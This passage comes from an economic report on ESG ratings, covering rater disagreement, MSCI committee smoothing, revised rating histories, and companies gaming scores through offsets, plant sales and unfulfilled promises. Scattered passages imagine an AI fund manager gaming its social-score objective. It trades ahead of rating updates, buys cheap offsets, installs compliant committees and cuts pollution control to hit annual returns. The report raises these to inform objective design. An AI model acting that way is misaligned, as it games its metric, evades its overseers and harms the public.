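*The Market for ESG Ratings* (Azarmsa and Shapiro, 2026) develops this point in a model of competing raters, each of which can specialise in one category or divide its effort between two. Suppose each rater has time to check 100 records. Two specialists can check 100 emissions records and 100 safety records between them. Two generalists might both check the same 50 emissions records and the same 50 safety records, so they would disagree less but investors would learn half as much.

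Competition can still push raters to cover several issues rather than specialise in one. An investor who will buy only companies that are both clean and safe has little use for an emissions rating alone, so each rater adds a safety rating to make its product more attractive. This is most likely when investors care a lot about ESG, so stronger demand for good companies can leave investors with less information about them.

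Greenwashing makes this worse in the model. Investors who distrust companies' disclosures want good news in several categories before they buy, which makes a specialist's rating less valuable on its own. A large public fund could avoid part of the problem by paying for several specialist ratings, since no single rating would have to be sufficient.

Azarmsa and Shapiro suggest that the 38% of disagreement due to scope may reflect useful specialisation, and they argue that regulators should not try to reduce disagreement for its own sake. They accept that noise and different measurement methods also cause disagreement. The 38% probably overstates specialisation, because much of it comes from MSCI's exposure scores. Among the other five raters, which mostly cover a broad range of topics, scope accounts for less than a quarter of the disagreement.

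Still, Kim and colleagues' model changes how to read a study they cite. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that established raters disagreed less after Sustainalytics entered the market in 2010. This could mean that competition improved their ratings, or that they started covering the same ground.

### Committees and grade thresholds at MSCI

Raters also have commercial reasons to publish one score rather than another. Investors often hold or sell shares based on letter grades, so a grade change can force them into costly trades. *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*, a working paper by Berg, Cornaggia, Foroni and Tripoli, examines whether this affects MSCI's ratings. MIT Sloan describes the paper in *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026).

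A committee at MSCI reviews a proposed rating if it would move a company up to AAA or down to CCC or change its grade by two or more notches, if the analyst thinks the model has misjudged the company, or if the data are doubtful. Berg and his co-authors reconstructed the scores that MSCI's published rules would have produced and compared them with the scores MSCI published. They used monthly ratings from 2014 to 2022, covering about 16,000 companies a year.

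The published scores bunched just below the thresholds for higher grades and just above the thresholds for lower ones. Suppose a grade covers scores from 4 to 6 and the model moves a company from 5.5 to 6.1. A committee that wanted to avoid an upgrade might settle on 5.9. The reconstructed scores from before the committee stage did not bunch, which suggests that the committees caused the bunching.

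The adjustments also tended to be larger when the new rating would have moved away from a competitor's. This could mean that MSCI imitated its competitor, or that both responded to the same facts. A test of these explanations used the past scores of another large rater, which had rewritten them in 2020. MSCI's adjustments followed the scores that existed at the time rather than the rewritten ones. This makes imitation more plausible, but those scores also reflected what was public then, so shared information remains a possible explanation.

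According to MIT Sloan, 24.3% of the 129,702 annual company ratings that a committee reassessed changed grade, with 20,588 upgrades and 10,944 downgrades. These counts are weaker evidence than the bunching, because upgrades could outnumber downgrades if companies improved or disclosed more. A low rate of change would also show suppression only if it were known how many grades should have changed.

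In *What a Recent Working Paper Gets Wrong About MSCI ESG Ratings*, MSCI (2026) rejects the working paper's findings. MSCI says that its analysts cannot see competitors' scores and that the researchers could not fully reproduce its method, partly because they overlooked a 2020 update. It also reports that at least 25% of its ratings change each year, and that about 9,000 scores from April 2026 show no systematic bunching near the thresholds.

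The objection about reconstruction is serious because the case against the committees depends on knowing what the scores were before the committees intervened. The 2026 scores are less relevant to what happened between 2014 and 2022, and MSCI refers to historical patterns that it has since addressed. MSCI also lets clients see the scores from before committee adjustments, so a client with records from those years could check the reconstruction directly.

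The effect on share prices is also open to interpretation. Companies' shares fell by an average of 2.8% in the year after a downgrade, but did not fall similarly when a committee apparently blocked one. Berg and his co-authors conclude that investors missed a warning, but the same pattern would appear if the blocked downgrades were undeserved.

An AI manager could exploit delays in the ratings. *Can US equity funds time ESG* (2026) notes that MSCI updates the data behind its ratings continuously but releases final scores once a year. A system that tracked the data could often predict which companies were due for an upgrade, buy them beforehand and collect a higher S when the new scores came out. This would reward the system for good forecasting rather than for any social improvement.

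### Paying clients and rewritten histories

Investors pay for most ESG ratings, but some raters belong to companies that also sell services to the businesses they rate. In *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) studied ESG ratings after Moody's and S&P, which charge companies for credit ratings, each bought an ESG rater. The two ESG raters began giving higher scores to companies that were already paying their new owners. The study compared clients with non-clients and used the average of three other raters as a benchmark. Mirova puts the effect at about 17% of a standard deviation. That is modest for one company, but the tie would be much stronger if a public fund owned both a rater and the companies being rated.

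Raters can also change scores long after publishing them. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared copies of Refinitiv's historical ratings downloaded at different times. *Discussion of “Rewriting History II”* (Liang, 2021) dates the two main downloads to September 2018 and September 2020. They contained 29,828 annual ratings of companies in 72 countries for 2011 to 2017, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Revisionist History in ESG Ratings* (2021). Every overall score differed between the two copies, with 87% lower in the later copy and 13% higher.

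A rater that changes its method can have a legitimate reason to rewrite old scores, because applying the new method to earlier years lets users compare companies over time. Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* reports that a Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the allegation of unannounced changes. But the rewriting continued after the method changed, and Berg later found differences between two downloads made only six weeks apart in early 2021.

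*Is History Repeating Itself?* found that companies with high scores had better stock returns in the rewritten data, but not in the original data. A public fund that tested its objective on the rewritten data might conclude that a high S comes with a high R, and that social goals cost nothing. An investor who had bought companies on the scores available at the time would not have seen that benefit. The fund would need to keep dated copies of every score it uses, both for tests like this and to check later what its AI manager was responding to.

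### Agreement, accuracy and gaming

A low correlation between two ratings limits how accurate both can be. Two ratings with a correlation of 0.54 cannot both have a correlation above 0.88 with any one target. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each has a correlation of about 0.73 with the target. So at least one rating contains substantial error, or the raters have different targets, or both. The evidence on measurement and scope suggests both.

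Correlations are much less informative about whether companies game the ratings. Suppose companies' real conduct has a variance of 1, and each of two raters adds an independent error, also with a variance of 1. The two ratings then have a correlation of 0.5. Now suppose some companies publish impressive pledges that both raters reward equally. If the resulting boost also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to real conduct, their correlation rises but both ratings become less accurate.

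| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of each rating with real conduct | 0.71 | 0.58 |

If only one of the raters rewards the pledges, the correlation between the ratings falls to 0.41. If every company publishes the same pledges and gains equally from them, the correlation stays at 0.5. Gaming can therefore raise the correlation, lower it or leave it unchanged. Ratings would also agree more if raters copied one another, as Berg and his co-authors suspect happens at MSCI, but investors would learn nothing new from that agreement.

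## Natural experiments: what companies do when the scoring rules change

Highly rated companies may behave better than poorly rated ones for reasons other than wanting a good rating. A haulier that fits better brakes to save on insurance will also tend to score well on safety. Comparing the two groups therefore does not show how ratings affect what companies do.

A change in a rater's method avoids much of this problem. Suppose a rater rewrites its formula overnight, and 50 of the 100 hauliers it covers lose ten points even though their lorries and drivers haven't changed. If the downgraded hauliers then behave differently from the others, the score is the likely cause. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an outside event has changed some companies' scores but not their conduct.

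Researchers usually calculate a difference in differences. If hauliers downgraded under the new rules raise their safety spending from 2% of revenue to 3%, while the others go from 2% to 2.5%, the estimated effect of the downgrade is half a percentage point. The other half point of the increase would probably have happened anyway. The estimate is wrong if the two groups' spending was already changing at different rates, or if the rater changed its formula because companies had begun to change.

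Raters revise their methods often enough to provide many natural experiments. S&P Global (2026), which sells ESG scores, complains that updates at many providers cause abrupt swings in scores that are unrelated to companies' performance. In 2025 the rater JUST Capital cut its dataset from 236 data points to 85, according to ERM.

### More weight and a higher score in the same month

*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) studied 300 companies that Sustainalytics rated every month from August 2009 to September 2019. Sustainalytics scored each company from 0 to 100 on about 60 criteria and often changed the criteria's weights. The paper gives the example of one unnamed company, and some of its criteria in September and October 2011 were as follows:

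| Criterion | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes to improve suppliers' environmental performance | 1% → 2% | 0 → 25 |
| Other programmes to reduce environmental impacts | 1% → 1.5% | 25 → 50 |
| Environmental management system | 0.5% → 2% | 60 → 60 |
| Programmes and targets to reduce water use | 2% → 2% | 25 → 100 |

In the first two rows, the score rose as soon as the criterion's weight increased. But the management system score did not change when its weight quadrupled, and the water score jumped although its weight stayed the same. One company is weak evidence, so Cornaggia and Cornaggia used nearly 1.8 million monthly scores. Their main regression controls for a company's usual score on a criterion, for months when all of its scores moved, and for months when every company's score on that criterion moved.

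Each extra percentage point of weight was associated with a 0.90-point rise in the score in the same month. That rise is about 14% of what the paper calls a typical monthly change, not 14% of the score. The average weight rose by less than a percentage point, from 1.54% to 1.98%, and the average score rose from 46.2 to 47.2.

Most companies probably did nothing. Scores tend to move in large steps, and if each step is 25 points, an average rise of one point means one company in 25 moved up a step. The effect on the overall rating was also tiny, because at a weight of 2%, one more point on a criterion adds 0.02 points to the total.

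It is also unclear how long the gain lasted. The regression includes the weights one month earlier and one month later, and their coefficients of −0.38 and −0.44 together nearly cancel the 0.90. Neither coefficient is statistically significant, however. The study is therefore better evidence of a jump when the weight changed than of a lasting improvement.

The pattern across criteria fits the prediction that companies first improve the indicators that are easiest to improve. Companies responded most in the category Sustainalytics calls preparedness, which includes many criteria that a company can meet by drafting a policy, for example on money laundering or human rights. Scores did not fall when a criterion lost weight, perhaps because a company has no reason to withdraw a policy it has already written.

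### Why the scores rose so quickly

Companies rarely change their operations within a month, so Cornaggia and Cornaggia tested whether conduct had really improved and also looked for other explanations.

For that test, they took the part of each score that the weights could predict and checked whether it went with fewer damaging incidents in RepRisk, a database of news about corporate misconduct. It did not, either in the same month or over the following year. They then ran the same test on environmental criteria and the toxic chemicals that companies report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Only two of 42 regressions linked the weight-driven part of the score to a statistically detectable reduction. Both reductions were in chemicals sent off site two years later, and they were at most 0.005 standard deviations. At the paper's 10% significance level, chance alone would produce about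 four detectable results, up or down, in 42 tests.

These tests can rule out a large improvement more easily than a small one. If only one company in 25 responded, even a real change in its conduct would hardly affect average toxic releases.

Another possibility is that Sustainalytics changed how it measured a criterion when it changed the weight. This would explain why scores became more volatile in those months. But a new way of measuring should raise some scores and lower others, whereas the average score rose. The rise doesn't rule out a change in measurement, because analysts who start to take a criterion more seriously may search harder and find policies they had missed.

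Companies averaged 61.5 points on the criteria that Sustainalytics dropped and 47.6 on those it introduced, so it does not seem to have favored companies by dropping criteria on which they did badly.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia favour the explanation that companies influenced the rater. Before publishing a rating, Sustainalytics sent the company a draft report and asked for comments. Its head of research wrote that some companies' staff "forcefully argue for their point of view". The response to new weights was generally larger at companies with more ESG funds among their shareholders and at those with more European revenue, although neither pattern is strong.

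The feedback stage explains the speed, but not every comment from a company is metric gaming. The score rises equally whether a company corrects an error by pointing out a ten-year-old policy or games the rating by writing the policy the day before. An AI manager that controlled thousands of companies could comment on all their draft reports at once and have the missing policies ready.

### Carbon offsets after a downgrade

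Adopting a new policy satisfies only the criteria that require one. A company that wants to appear to emit less carbon can buy offsets. Each one is a credit for preventing or removing one tonne of emissions somewhere else, for example by building a wind farm or protecting a forest. The company retires the credit so that nobody else can use it, and counts the tonne towards its own climate goals. If the developer would have built the wind farm anyway, the credit represents no real reduction.

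Kim, Li and Wu (2025), in *Carbon Offsets*, distinguish the emissions that most outsiders see from the true ones:

perceived emissions = e − a − o

true emissions = e − a − qo

where e is what the company would otherwise emit, a is what it cuts itself, o is the number of offsets and q is their quality, from 0 to 1. Suppose a company would emit 100 tonnes and retires 25 credits, of which only a fifth represent real reductions. Its perceived emissions are 75 tonnes and its true emissions are 95.

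Kim, Li and Wu traced the carbon credits that 1,389 listed companies retired from four major registries between 2005 and 2023. About 70% of the credits cost less than $4 a tonne. Cutting a tonne of emissions internally cost companies $159 on average, around forty times as much as the average offset. This ratio is close to the 50 that Cartellier and colleagues assumed in their model of greenwashing.

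The real ratio is probably lower, because the $159 comes from dividing a project's cost by a single year's reduction. If new equipment cuts emissions for ten years, the cost is about $16 a tonne, which is still four times the price of the average offset.

The natural experiment began at the end of 2018, when Sustainalytics introduced its rating of unmanaged risk. It published both the old and new scores for most of the following year, so Kim, Li and Wu could compare them for the same company in the same month. Companies moved by an average of about 20 percentiles within their industries. The new rankings were also more closely linked to emissions per dollar of sales, which gave downgraded companies a reason to look cleaner.

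Downgraded companies bought more offsets than companies that had not lost rank.

| Downgraded companies | Extra offsets, as a share of the company's direct emissions in 2018 |
|---|---|
| All | 24–25% |
| High cost of cutting emissions | 41–57% |
| No climate oversight by the board or climate incentives for managers | 16–18% |
| Industries where companies' emissions differ little | 21% |

Companies that could cut emissions cheaply did so and did not buy more offsets. In industries where rivals have similar emissions, buying a few offsets can move a company several places up the ranking, which may explain the last row.

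Kim, Li and Wu report that companies with board oversight did not increase their use of offsets. Oddly, the estimate for companies without oversight is below the average for all downgraded companies. The evidence on offset quality is easier to interpret. Only companies with oversight shifted towards credits from projects rated by BeZero Carbon, a firm that grades offsets. This is a crude test of quality, since BeZero has rated only about 17% of the projects.

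Many of the companies that bought offsets emit little, so the percentages correspond to small sums. Kim, Li and Wu estimate that the typical response of a company without a board ESG committee cost about $43,000. Such a company's direct emissions average 18,347 tonnes, and they multiply 18% of that by a price of $13 a tonne. At $4.20 a tonne, the average price across the projects in their data, the cost would be about $14,000.

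Fossil fuel and industrial companies, which regulators and investors watch closely, instead cut their direct emissions after a downgrade and bought no more offsets than before. Those that did use offsets became more likely to choose rated ones. Consumer and service companies bought more offsets, but the quality was no better. Some of the emissions cuts could have come from selling polluting plants to other owners, a problem discussed in the next section.

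Cheap offsets also seem to have helped downgraded companies recover. Those that used unrated offsets soon regained much of their ranking and their institutional investors, as did those that made large cuts in their own emissions. Companies that did neither stayed at their lower rank for at least three years. Sustainalytics confirmed in interviews that its ratings do not examine offset claims beyond what companies disclose.

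The evidence for this recovery is weaker than the evidence that downgrades led to more offsets. Companies lost rank because Sustainalytics changed its method, but they chose how to respond. A company that buys offsets may also publish a longer report, and the report could have raised its score instead. The downgraded companies may also have differed from the others, because the new rankings were harsher on heavy emitters. This is less of a worry because both groups' use of offsets had followed the same trend before the change.

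### Refinitiv stops giving half marks for silence

Until April 2020, Refinitiv gave a company half marks on a yes-or-no question if it had not disclosed the answer. After that it gave zero. This change caused many of the rewritten scores described in the previous section. Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, compared the old and new scores of 6,149 companies. About 86% of the companies lost points, and the average score fell by 7.8 points out of 100.

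Companies that had lost more points improved more over the next few years, by about a quarter of a point for each extra point lost. Among those that had lost more than ten points, the share with a sustainability report rose from about 40% to over 80% within two years. The share with a board sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. A company's score was almost ten points higher after it introduced a report and about seven points higher after it set up a committee.

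Only Refinitiv changed its rules, but S&P Global's scores for the companies that had lost points also rose, probably because both raters could read the same new reports.

Companies that had lost more points did not cut their direct emissions more than others. Emissions per dollar of revenue fell most at companies that had gained points from the change, although these started from a higher level and may have had more to cut. Kiesel and Schnitzler suggest that new reports and committees might need more time to affect emissions.

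This is a much less clean experiment than the one at Sustainalytics. The companies that disclosed least necessarily lost the most, but they had already started to catch up in 2019 and did not do so any faster in 2020. Kiesel and Schnitzler therefore do not attribute the new reports to the rule change, and suggest that Refinitiv may have been responding to a shift that was already under way. The case for a causal effect is slightly stronger with S&P's scores, where the companies began to catch up only in 2020.

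### Answering CDP's questionnaire

CDP (2024) publishes the weights on its scoring categories, which vary by sector, so companies can see which categories count most. Callery (2023) found in *The influence of strategic disclosure on corporate climate performance ratings* that companies widely use strategic disclosure to obtain higher CDP ratings. This worked especially well for forward-looking answers, which nobody can check yet.

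In a newer study, Callery rebuilt CDP's scoring method to see how many marks each answer earned. Companies put more effort into the answers that carried more marks, and changed what they disclosed when CDP changed the marks. On average, higher ratings were not associated with better performance on carbon emissions.

CDP's own figures look much better. CDP Turkey (2026) reports that 15% of the companies assessed reached CDP's top level in at least one theme, and that these companies are reducing emissions four times faster than their peers. The top group could be cutting faster even if ratings and emissions are unrelated across all companies. But this does not show that the rating caused the cuts, because companies already cutting quickly are well placed to reach the top level.

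Companies can also soften bad news without leaving it out. According to *Reluctant Disclosure and Transparency*, companies use more complex language when they report unfavourable environmental information, which reduces the damage to their environmental ratings.

### Evidence of real improvement

Some companies improve after a bad rating. Chatterji and Toffel (2010) were among the first to study how companies react when a rater first covers them. According to Kiesel and Schnitzler's summary, companies with poor first ratings later improved more than those with good ones. But companies tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, so this comparison may overstate the effect of the rating. The fossil fuel and industrial companies in Kim, Li and Wu's study are stronger evidence, because a change in the rating method caused their downgrades.

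What a rater publishes may also matter. *Climate change disclosure ratings* (Bui, Chelli and Houqe, 2021) examined 1,848 annual observations of companies that answered CDP's questionnaire between 2011 and 2015. Poorly rated companies improved their disclosure scores in later years but tended not to reduce their emissions intensity. Publishing the emissions intensity itself seemed to have slightly more effect, since the heaviest polluters then improved more than cleaner companies. The paper describes this effect as limited, and part of it could again be companies returning to normal after a bad year.

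Interviews with companies mostly suggest that they respond to ESG ratings with paperwork. Kiesel and Schnitzler cite one study of 18 Italian companies, which mainly improved their disclosure, and another of 60 companies in several countries, which often took symbolic steps. Not every company tries to improve its rating. *Corporate Management of Environmental, Social, and Governance Ratings and Rating Divergence* (2026) sorts 13 listed German companies into four types, including "passive receivers" and "selective engagers".

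### What decides the response

Companies respond to ratings largely because their investors and customers want them. ERM surveyed 386 companies between May and July 2025, and the Society for Corporate Governance's *ESG ratings arena state of play* (2025) summarises the answers. Investor demand was the main reason for dealing with raters at 46% of companies, down from 57% in 2023. Customer demand was the main reason at 23%, up from 7%. Another 23% mainly wanted to assess their own performance. ERM's *Demand for ESG ratings remains strong but companies seek more alignment* adds that 84% planned to continue engaging with ratings.

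A company that wants to satisfy investors or customers will choose the cheapest step they accept. If a criterion only asks for a policy, the company will write one. When the criterion concerns emissions, its choice depends on how much real cuts cost and whether anyone looks closely at the alternative. After the Sustainalytics downgrade, companies that could cut emissions cheaply did so, as did the closely watched heavy emitters. A consumer brand had little reason to pay more if its customers could not tell a good offset from a bad one.

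A company's audience may even prefer a lower score. BYU Marriott (2022) describes a study of 379 companies in the 1990s, when ratings of corporate responsibility were new. Companies cut their charitable giving by 25% after receiving high marks for philanthropy. The researchers suggest a good rating can be unwelcome if it measures something society does not value. Rewarding a high score can therefore reduce the conduct it measures if an audience that matters more to the company disapproves of that conduct.

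An AI manager would face the same prices. Suppose its companies emit 100 million tonnes of carbon a year and S rewards a 25% cut in emissions after offsets. Buying credits at $4.20 a tonne would cost $105 million, while real cuts at $159 a tonne would cost almost $4 billion. If S does not distinguish between credits and real cuts, the manager will buy the credits.

Board oversight would be an unreliable safeguard for this fund. Setting up a sustainability committee is associated with a gain of about seven points in a company's Refinitiv score, so the AI manager would have a reason to create one at every company, even if the members never questioned the use of carbon offsets. The manager might also appoint those members. Scrutiny seems to have pushed heavy emitters towards real emissions cuts, but part of it came from regulators and outside investors, and a fund that owned much of an economy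 would leave few other investors to provide it.

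## Ratings checked against pollution and other outcome records

The fossil fuel and industrial companies that reported lower emissions after a Sustainalytics downgrade may have cleaned up their plants or sold some of them. Determining which would require emissions records for each plant that continue after a sale, because a company's own reports cover only what it owns.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

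Congress created one such record, the US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), in a 1986 law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about local chemicals. Each year, a plant must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of a listed chemical it released if it has at least ten full-time employees, belongs to one of roughly 400 listed industries and handles more than a set quantity of that chemical. By 2020 the list covered more than 600 chemicals and chemical groups that harm people's health or the environment.

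Companies file these reports because the law requires it, not because investors ask, and the figures stay with the plant when its owner changes. However, KLD's environmental rating counts past toxic emissions against a company, so some agreement between the rating and the inventory is built in.

The TRI also has weaknesses. Plants report their own figures, although researchers generally find the data reliable, and they don't report until the middle of the following year. The TRI omits plants and quantities below its reporting thresholds, carbon dioxide, and everything outside the United States. Because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, careful studies repeat their tests with the EPA's toxicity weights.

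Records for other outcomes are often worse. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites research by Cohen and colleagues that found widespread misstatement of carbon emissions by listed US companies. As an alternative to company figures, *Socially responsible investing and multinationals' environmental harm* (Gianinazzi, Girard and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite readings of vegetation, which is less healthy where local pollution is high. Companies cannot alter those readings, but drought can also damage vegetation.

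### Selling the polluting plant

In *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) used the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) to study 888 sales of polluting US plants between 2000 and 2020. For each chemical, they compared the change in releases at sold plants with the change at plants that had not been sold.

Pollution did not measurably fall after plants were sold. In one of the main estimates that Duchin and colleagues presented in 2023, releases at sold plants rose by 2.4% relative to other plants (95% confidence interval: about −4% to +10%). This range rules out a large average improvement but not a small one. Sold plants did not recycle or treat more of their waste either.

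Duchin and colleagues found no reduction in pollution at the seller's or buyer's other plants after a sale. They checked these plants because a sale could still help the environment if the seller kept the plants it knew how to clean, or if the buyer cut pollution at its existing plants to make room for the new one. The sold plants also don't seem to have been obsolete ones that would soon close. Their revenue had been growing as fast as other plants' before the sale, and they survived at least as long afterwards. Sellers didn't seem to be replacing them with cleaner plants either, since they became less likely to acquire new plants.

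Sellers' environmental ratings still rose by 160% on average, and their overall ESG ratings by 103%, according to Duchin and colleagues. These percentages look large because KLD's score, the number of a company's strengths minus the number of its weaknesses, averages close to zero. In a 2022 draft by Duchin and colleagues, the environmental score rose by 0.22 points from a sample average of 0.15, equivalent to about one seller in five gaining a single strength or losing a single weakness.

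A seller's chance of facing an EPA enforcement action also fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 7%. Part of this drop is expected, because the EPA has less to inspect at a company with fewer polluting plants. Companies that sold non-polluting assets had no similar gains in ratings or enforcement, so the gains probably do not come from selling assets in general. This comparison does not show how much of the drop in enforcement is due to owning fewer polluting plants.

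Buyers tended to face less scrutiny than sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held, 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating and 5.2 points more likely to have had no recent environmental incident. These differences are modest, and the gap in private ownership was 7.9 points in earlier drafts. The differences may understate the shift towards private owners, since Duchin and colleagues excluded sales to private equity firms and other financial companies. They also reported in the abstract of an early draft that pollution per employee rose after a sale, but the published abstract does not include this finding.

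Many sellers seem to have kept access to what the plants produced. Duchin and colleagues compared each buyer with five other companies in the buyer's industry that had made acquisitions. A company that already had a supply contract or joint venture with the seller was 34 percentage points more likely to be the buyer than one without such ties. A random pick from the six would have a 17% chance of being the buyer. Sellers were also 7 points more likely to start doing business with the buyer after the sale than with the comparison companies, with which they rarely formed new ties. Sales of non-polluting assets did not show this pattern, so a general preference for selling to familiar companies probably doesn't explain it.

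Sellers also became about 12 percentage points more likely to highlight environmental improvements in calls with investors. In Moist (2025), *The Pollution Shell Game*, Xu describes the sales as "perfectly legal" and adds that rating agencies are doing what they can.

It is less clear how often companies respond to pressure by selling plants instead of cleaning them up. A rise of one standard deviation in environmental pressure was associated with a 54% relative increase in the likelihood of a sale, compared with 9–31% for closing plants or reducing pollution. But only about 0.3% of plants are sold this way in a year, so a 54% increase is less than 0.2 percentage points. If one plant in ten starts a project to reduce pollution each year, a 9% increase would be 0.9 points. Pressure could therefore add more clean-ups than sales, even though sales rise by a larger percentage.

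Duchin and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure to sell might reduce pollution in the long run. Owners may build fewer dirty plants if they expect to sell them at a poor price. The data show no sign of this so far, but sales of polluting plants have increased since 2015, and the effects could take longer to appear.

### Moving harm across a company's boundary

A company's score can improve when a transaction moves harm to another company, even if the rater covers both companies and measures their pollution perfectly.

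Suppose three plants each make a million units a year. The seller owns two of them, which release 2 and 6 tonnes of a chemical, and the buyer owns one that releases 10. The seller then sells its 6-tonne plant to the buyer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, tonnes per million units | 4 | 2 |
| Buyer, tonnes per million units | 10 | 8 |
| Average of the two companies | 7 | 5 |
| Total tonnes released | 18 | 18 |

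Both companies now look cleaner, because the plant was dirtier than the rest of the seller's business and cleaner than the rest of the buyer's. An average weighted by output would have stayed at 6 tonnes per million units. A fund that owned both companies could therefore raise an unweighted average score by moving plants between them.

The same thing can happen with other outcomes. If the haulier replaces its employed drivers with self-employed ones, its employee injury rate may fall even though just as many drivers get hurt. A company can also move its dirtiest work abroad, where the TRI doesn't cover it.

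Duchin and colleagues recommend that raters include pollution from a company's suppliers and partners. This would remove much of the gain from selling a plant and then buying its output. But suppliers' figures are often estimates, and a seller that stops buying from the plant would still look cleaner while the plant kept polluting under its new owner.

Investors can also remove pollution from their portfolios without reducing it, by selling the shares of polluting companies. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies reduce their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds own more of their shares. These funds did not seem to file more shareholder proposals or vote against directors more often, so managers may be trying to please their owners. The researchers suggest that companies may pollute more if green investors sell their shares. The findings are encouraging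 for a public fund that stays invested, if the companies did not reduce their emissions by selling plants.

### Two readings of companies' promises

In *Tilting the Wrong Firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2022) used Refinitiv's data on 7,232 companies from 2003 to 2020 to examine whether those with impressive policies and targets went on to perform better. They treated reports, policies, activities and targets as promises, and treated measured results and controversies as performance.

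To avoid choosing weights, they compared companies in pairs within each industry. One company beats another only if it does at least as well on every relevant indicator and better on at least one. A haulier with fewer injuries but higher emissions than a rival neither beats that rival nor loses to it. Each company's score is the number of companies it beats minus the number that beat it, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

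Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on promises had Refinitiv ratings 0.33 standard deviations higher. Those that scored one standard deviation higher on performance had ratings 0.05 standard deviations lower. Overall, promises did not lead to better performance even 15 years later. Greenhouse gases were a partial exception, since promises made in the most recent five years were associated with slightly lower emissions.

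Bams and van der Kroft concluded that empty promises inflated ratings. They also built a portfolio of the top-rated 10% of companies in each industry. Over the next year, it had 40% higher emissions than a benchmark without "sin stocks" such as tobacco, and more than three times as many controversies. Company size may explain part of the gap in controversies, because large companies get more press coverage.

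In a February 2023 draft, Bams and van der Kroft described companies' promises as easy to make. Their February 2026 paper, *Tilting the wrong firms?*, reaches the much more favourable conclusion that companies with many promises and weak results are in transition and that real improvements will follow.

| | 2022 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7,232 | 9,130 |
| Period | 2003–2020 | 2003–2022 |
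| Term for policies and targets | Promises | Aspirations |
| What ratings mostly reflect | Promises | Aspirations |
| Do they predict better overall performance? | No | Yes, but only those from the latest four years |
| Interpretation | Inflated ratings | Companies in transition |

The two versions agree about what ratings measure. In 2026, higher aspirations went with higher ratings at MSCI, FTSE, S&P and Sustainalytics. Performance was unrelated to ratings at MSCI and FTSE, and had a slight negative relationship with them at S&P and Sustainalytics. The two versions also use much the same ranking method, although the newer one has about twice as many annual observations and includes more small companies.

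The 2026 version compares its scores with EPA records. Companies with higher toxic releases relative to revenue had lower performance scores, as they should. Aspiration scores were unrelated to toxic releases, but were higher for companies with more pollution-prevention projects. They were also higher for companies with larger environmental fines. Bams and van der Kroft suggest that these companies make new commitments to limit the damage. That explanation fits the older reading at least as well as the new one.

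The best evidence for a real transition comes from patents, because inventing something costs more than writing a policy. In the 2026 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in the stakes held by investors who have signed the UN's Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) was followed by 15.6% more patents overall and 7.1% more patents for technology to limit climate change. But the investors may have picked companies that were already planning to innovate, and the study's use of earlier ownership figures only partly deals with this.

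The definition of a company in transition is also very broad, covering 74% of the sample. It includes every company between the 20th and 80th percentiles of performance in its industry, even those that have never improved, as well as most of the worst performers.

The timing of the improvements is also hard to interpret. The study found that the newest aspirations were most closely linked to current performance. If policies take years to work, a four-year-old policy should predict today's performance better than a new one. Bams and van der Kroft take the result to mean that companies have only recently started to act on their commitments, but companies might also write policies once their performance is already improving. These explanations are hard to separate because the oldest promises in the sample also come from a period when investors paid less attention to such promises.

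A better test would compare companies that set their first emissions target in 2020 with similar companies that did not, and follow both groups over time. If the targets lead to emissions cuts, the gap between the groups should grow each year rather than stay near zero. The test should use plant-level records where they exist and include plants that the companies have since sold. Otherwise a company could appear to keep its promise by selling its dirtiest plant.

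Even the 2026 version finds that companies did little to keep their promises on labour practices, business ethics or privacy. They acted most on green investment and, more slowly, on emissions, which investors watch closely. Companies may also lose little by breaking a promise. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted little when companies missed their carbon targets.

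### More pollution in years with tight earnings

A rating may also miss pollution that rises for a year and then falls back. Managers of listed companies are under pressure to meet stock analysts' forecasts of earnings per share. US companies release about 15% more toxic chemicals in years when they match the average forecast or beat it by up to two cents than in years when they miss it or beat it by more.

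Pollution-control equipment costs money to run, and some of it is easy to switch off. In 2009, the chipmaker Texas Instruments only just met its earnings forecast and released an extra 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas that devices called scrubbers can remove. Removal costs an estimated $20.6 million a ton, so not removing the extra gas would have added about 10 cents to pre-tax earnings per share. This calculation from public data does not prove that managers turned off the scrubbers to meet the forecast.

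Higher production does not seem to explain the general pattern, because companies did not produce unusually large amounts in those years. Sulphur dioxide emissions did not rise either. The EPA tracks the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air in real time, whereas companies report their TRI releases themselves, months later. Frequent outside measurement may therefore prevent this kind of corner-cutting, although companies may also be more careful with sulphur dioxide because it is more immediately dangerous.

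Companies with high environmental ratings pollute less on average and face fewer EPA penalties, so the ratings are informative. But in tight years, pollution rises more at these companies than at poorly rated ones. A good record may give them room to pollute more for a year without breaching a limit or losing their reputation. Within companies, the increase is also concentrated at the plants with the best records.

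If the fund judges its AI manager on annual returns, a manager slightly short of its target in December could tell hundreds of plants to spend less on pollution control. The cleanest plants could cut this spending the most without attracting attention. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) would not show the increase in pollution until the middle of the following year.

Companies seem to take advantage of this delay when they talk to investors. *Strategic Environmental Deception* found that companies with higher toxic releases used more evasive wording on investor calls. The link was stronger in the year of the pollution and the first half of the next year, when outsiders still knew little about the releases. Companies that had to start reporting newly listed chemicals between 2011 and 2019 also used more evasive language. Mandatory reporting gave the public better figures, but those companies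 may also have had more information they wanted to avoid discussing.

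## Bonuses and loans tied to social targets

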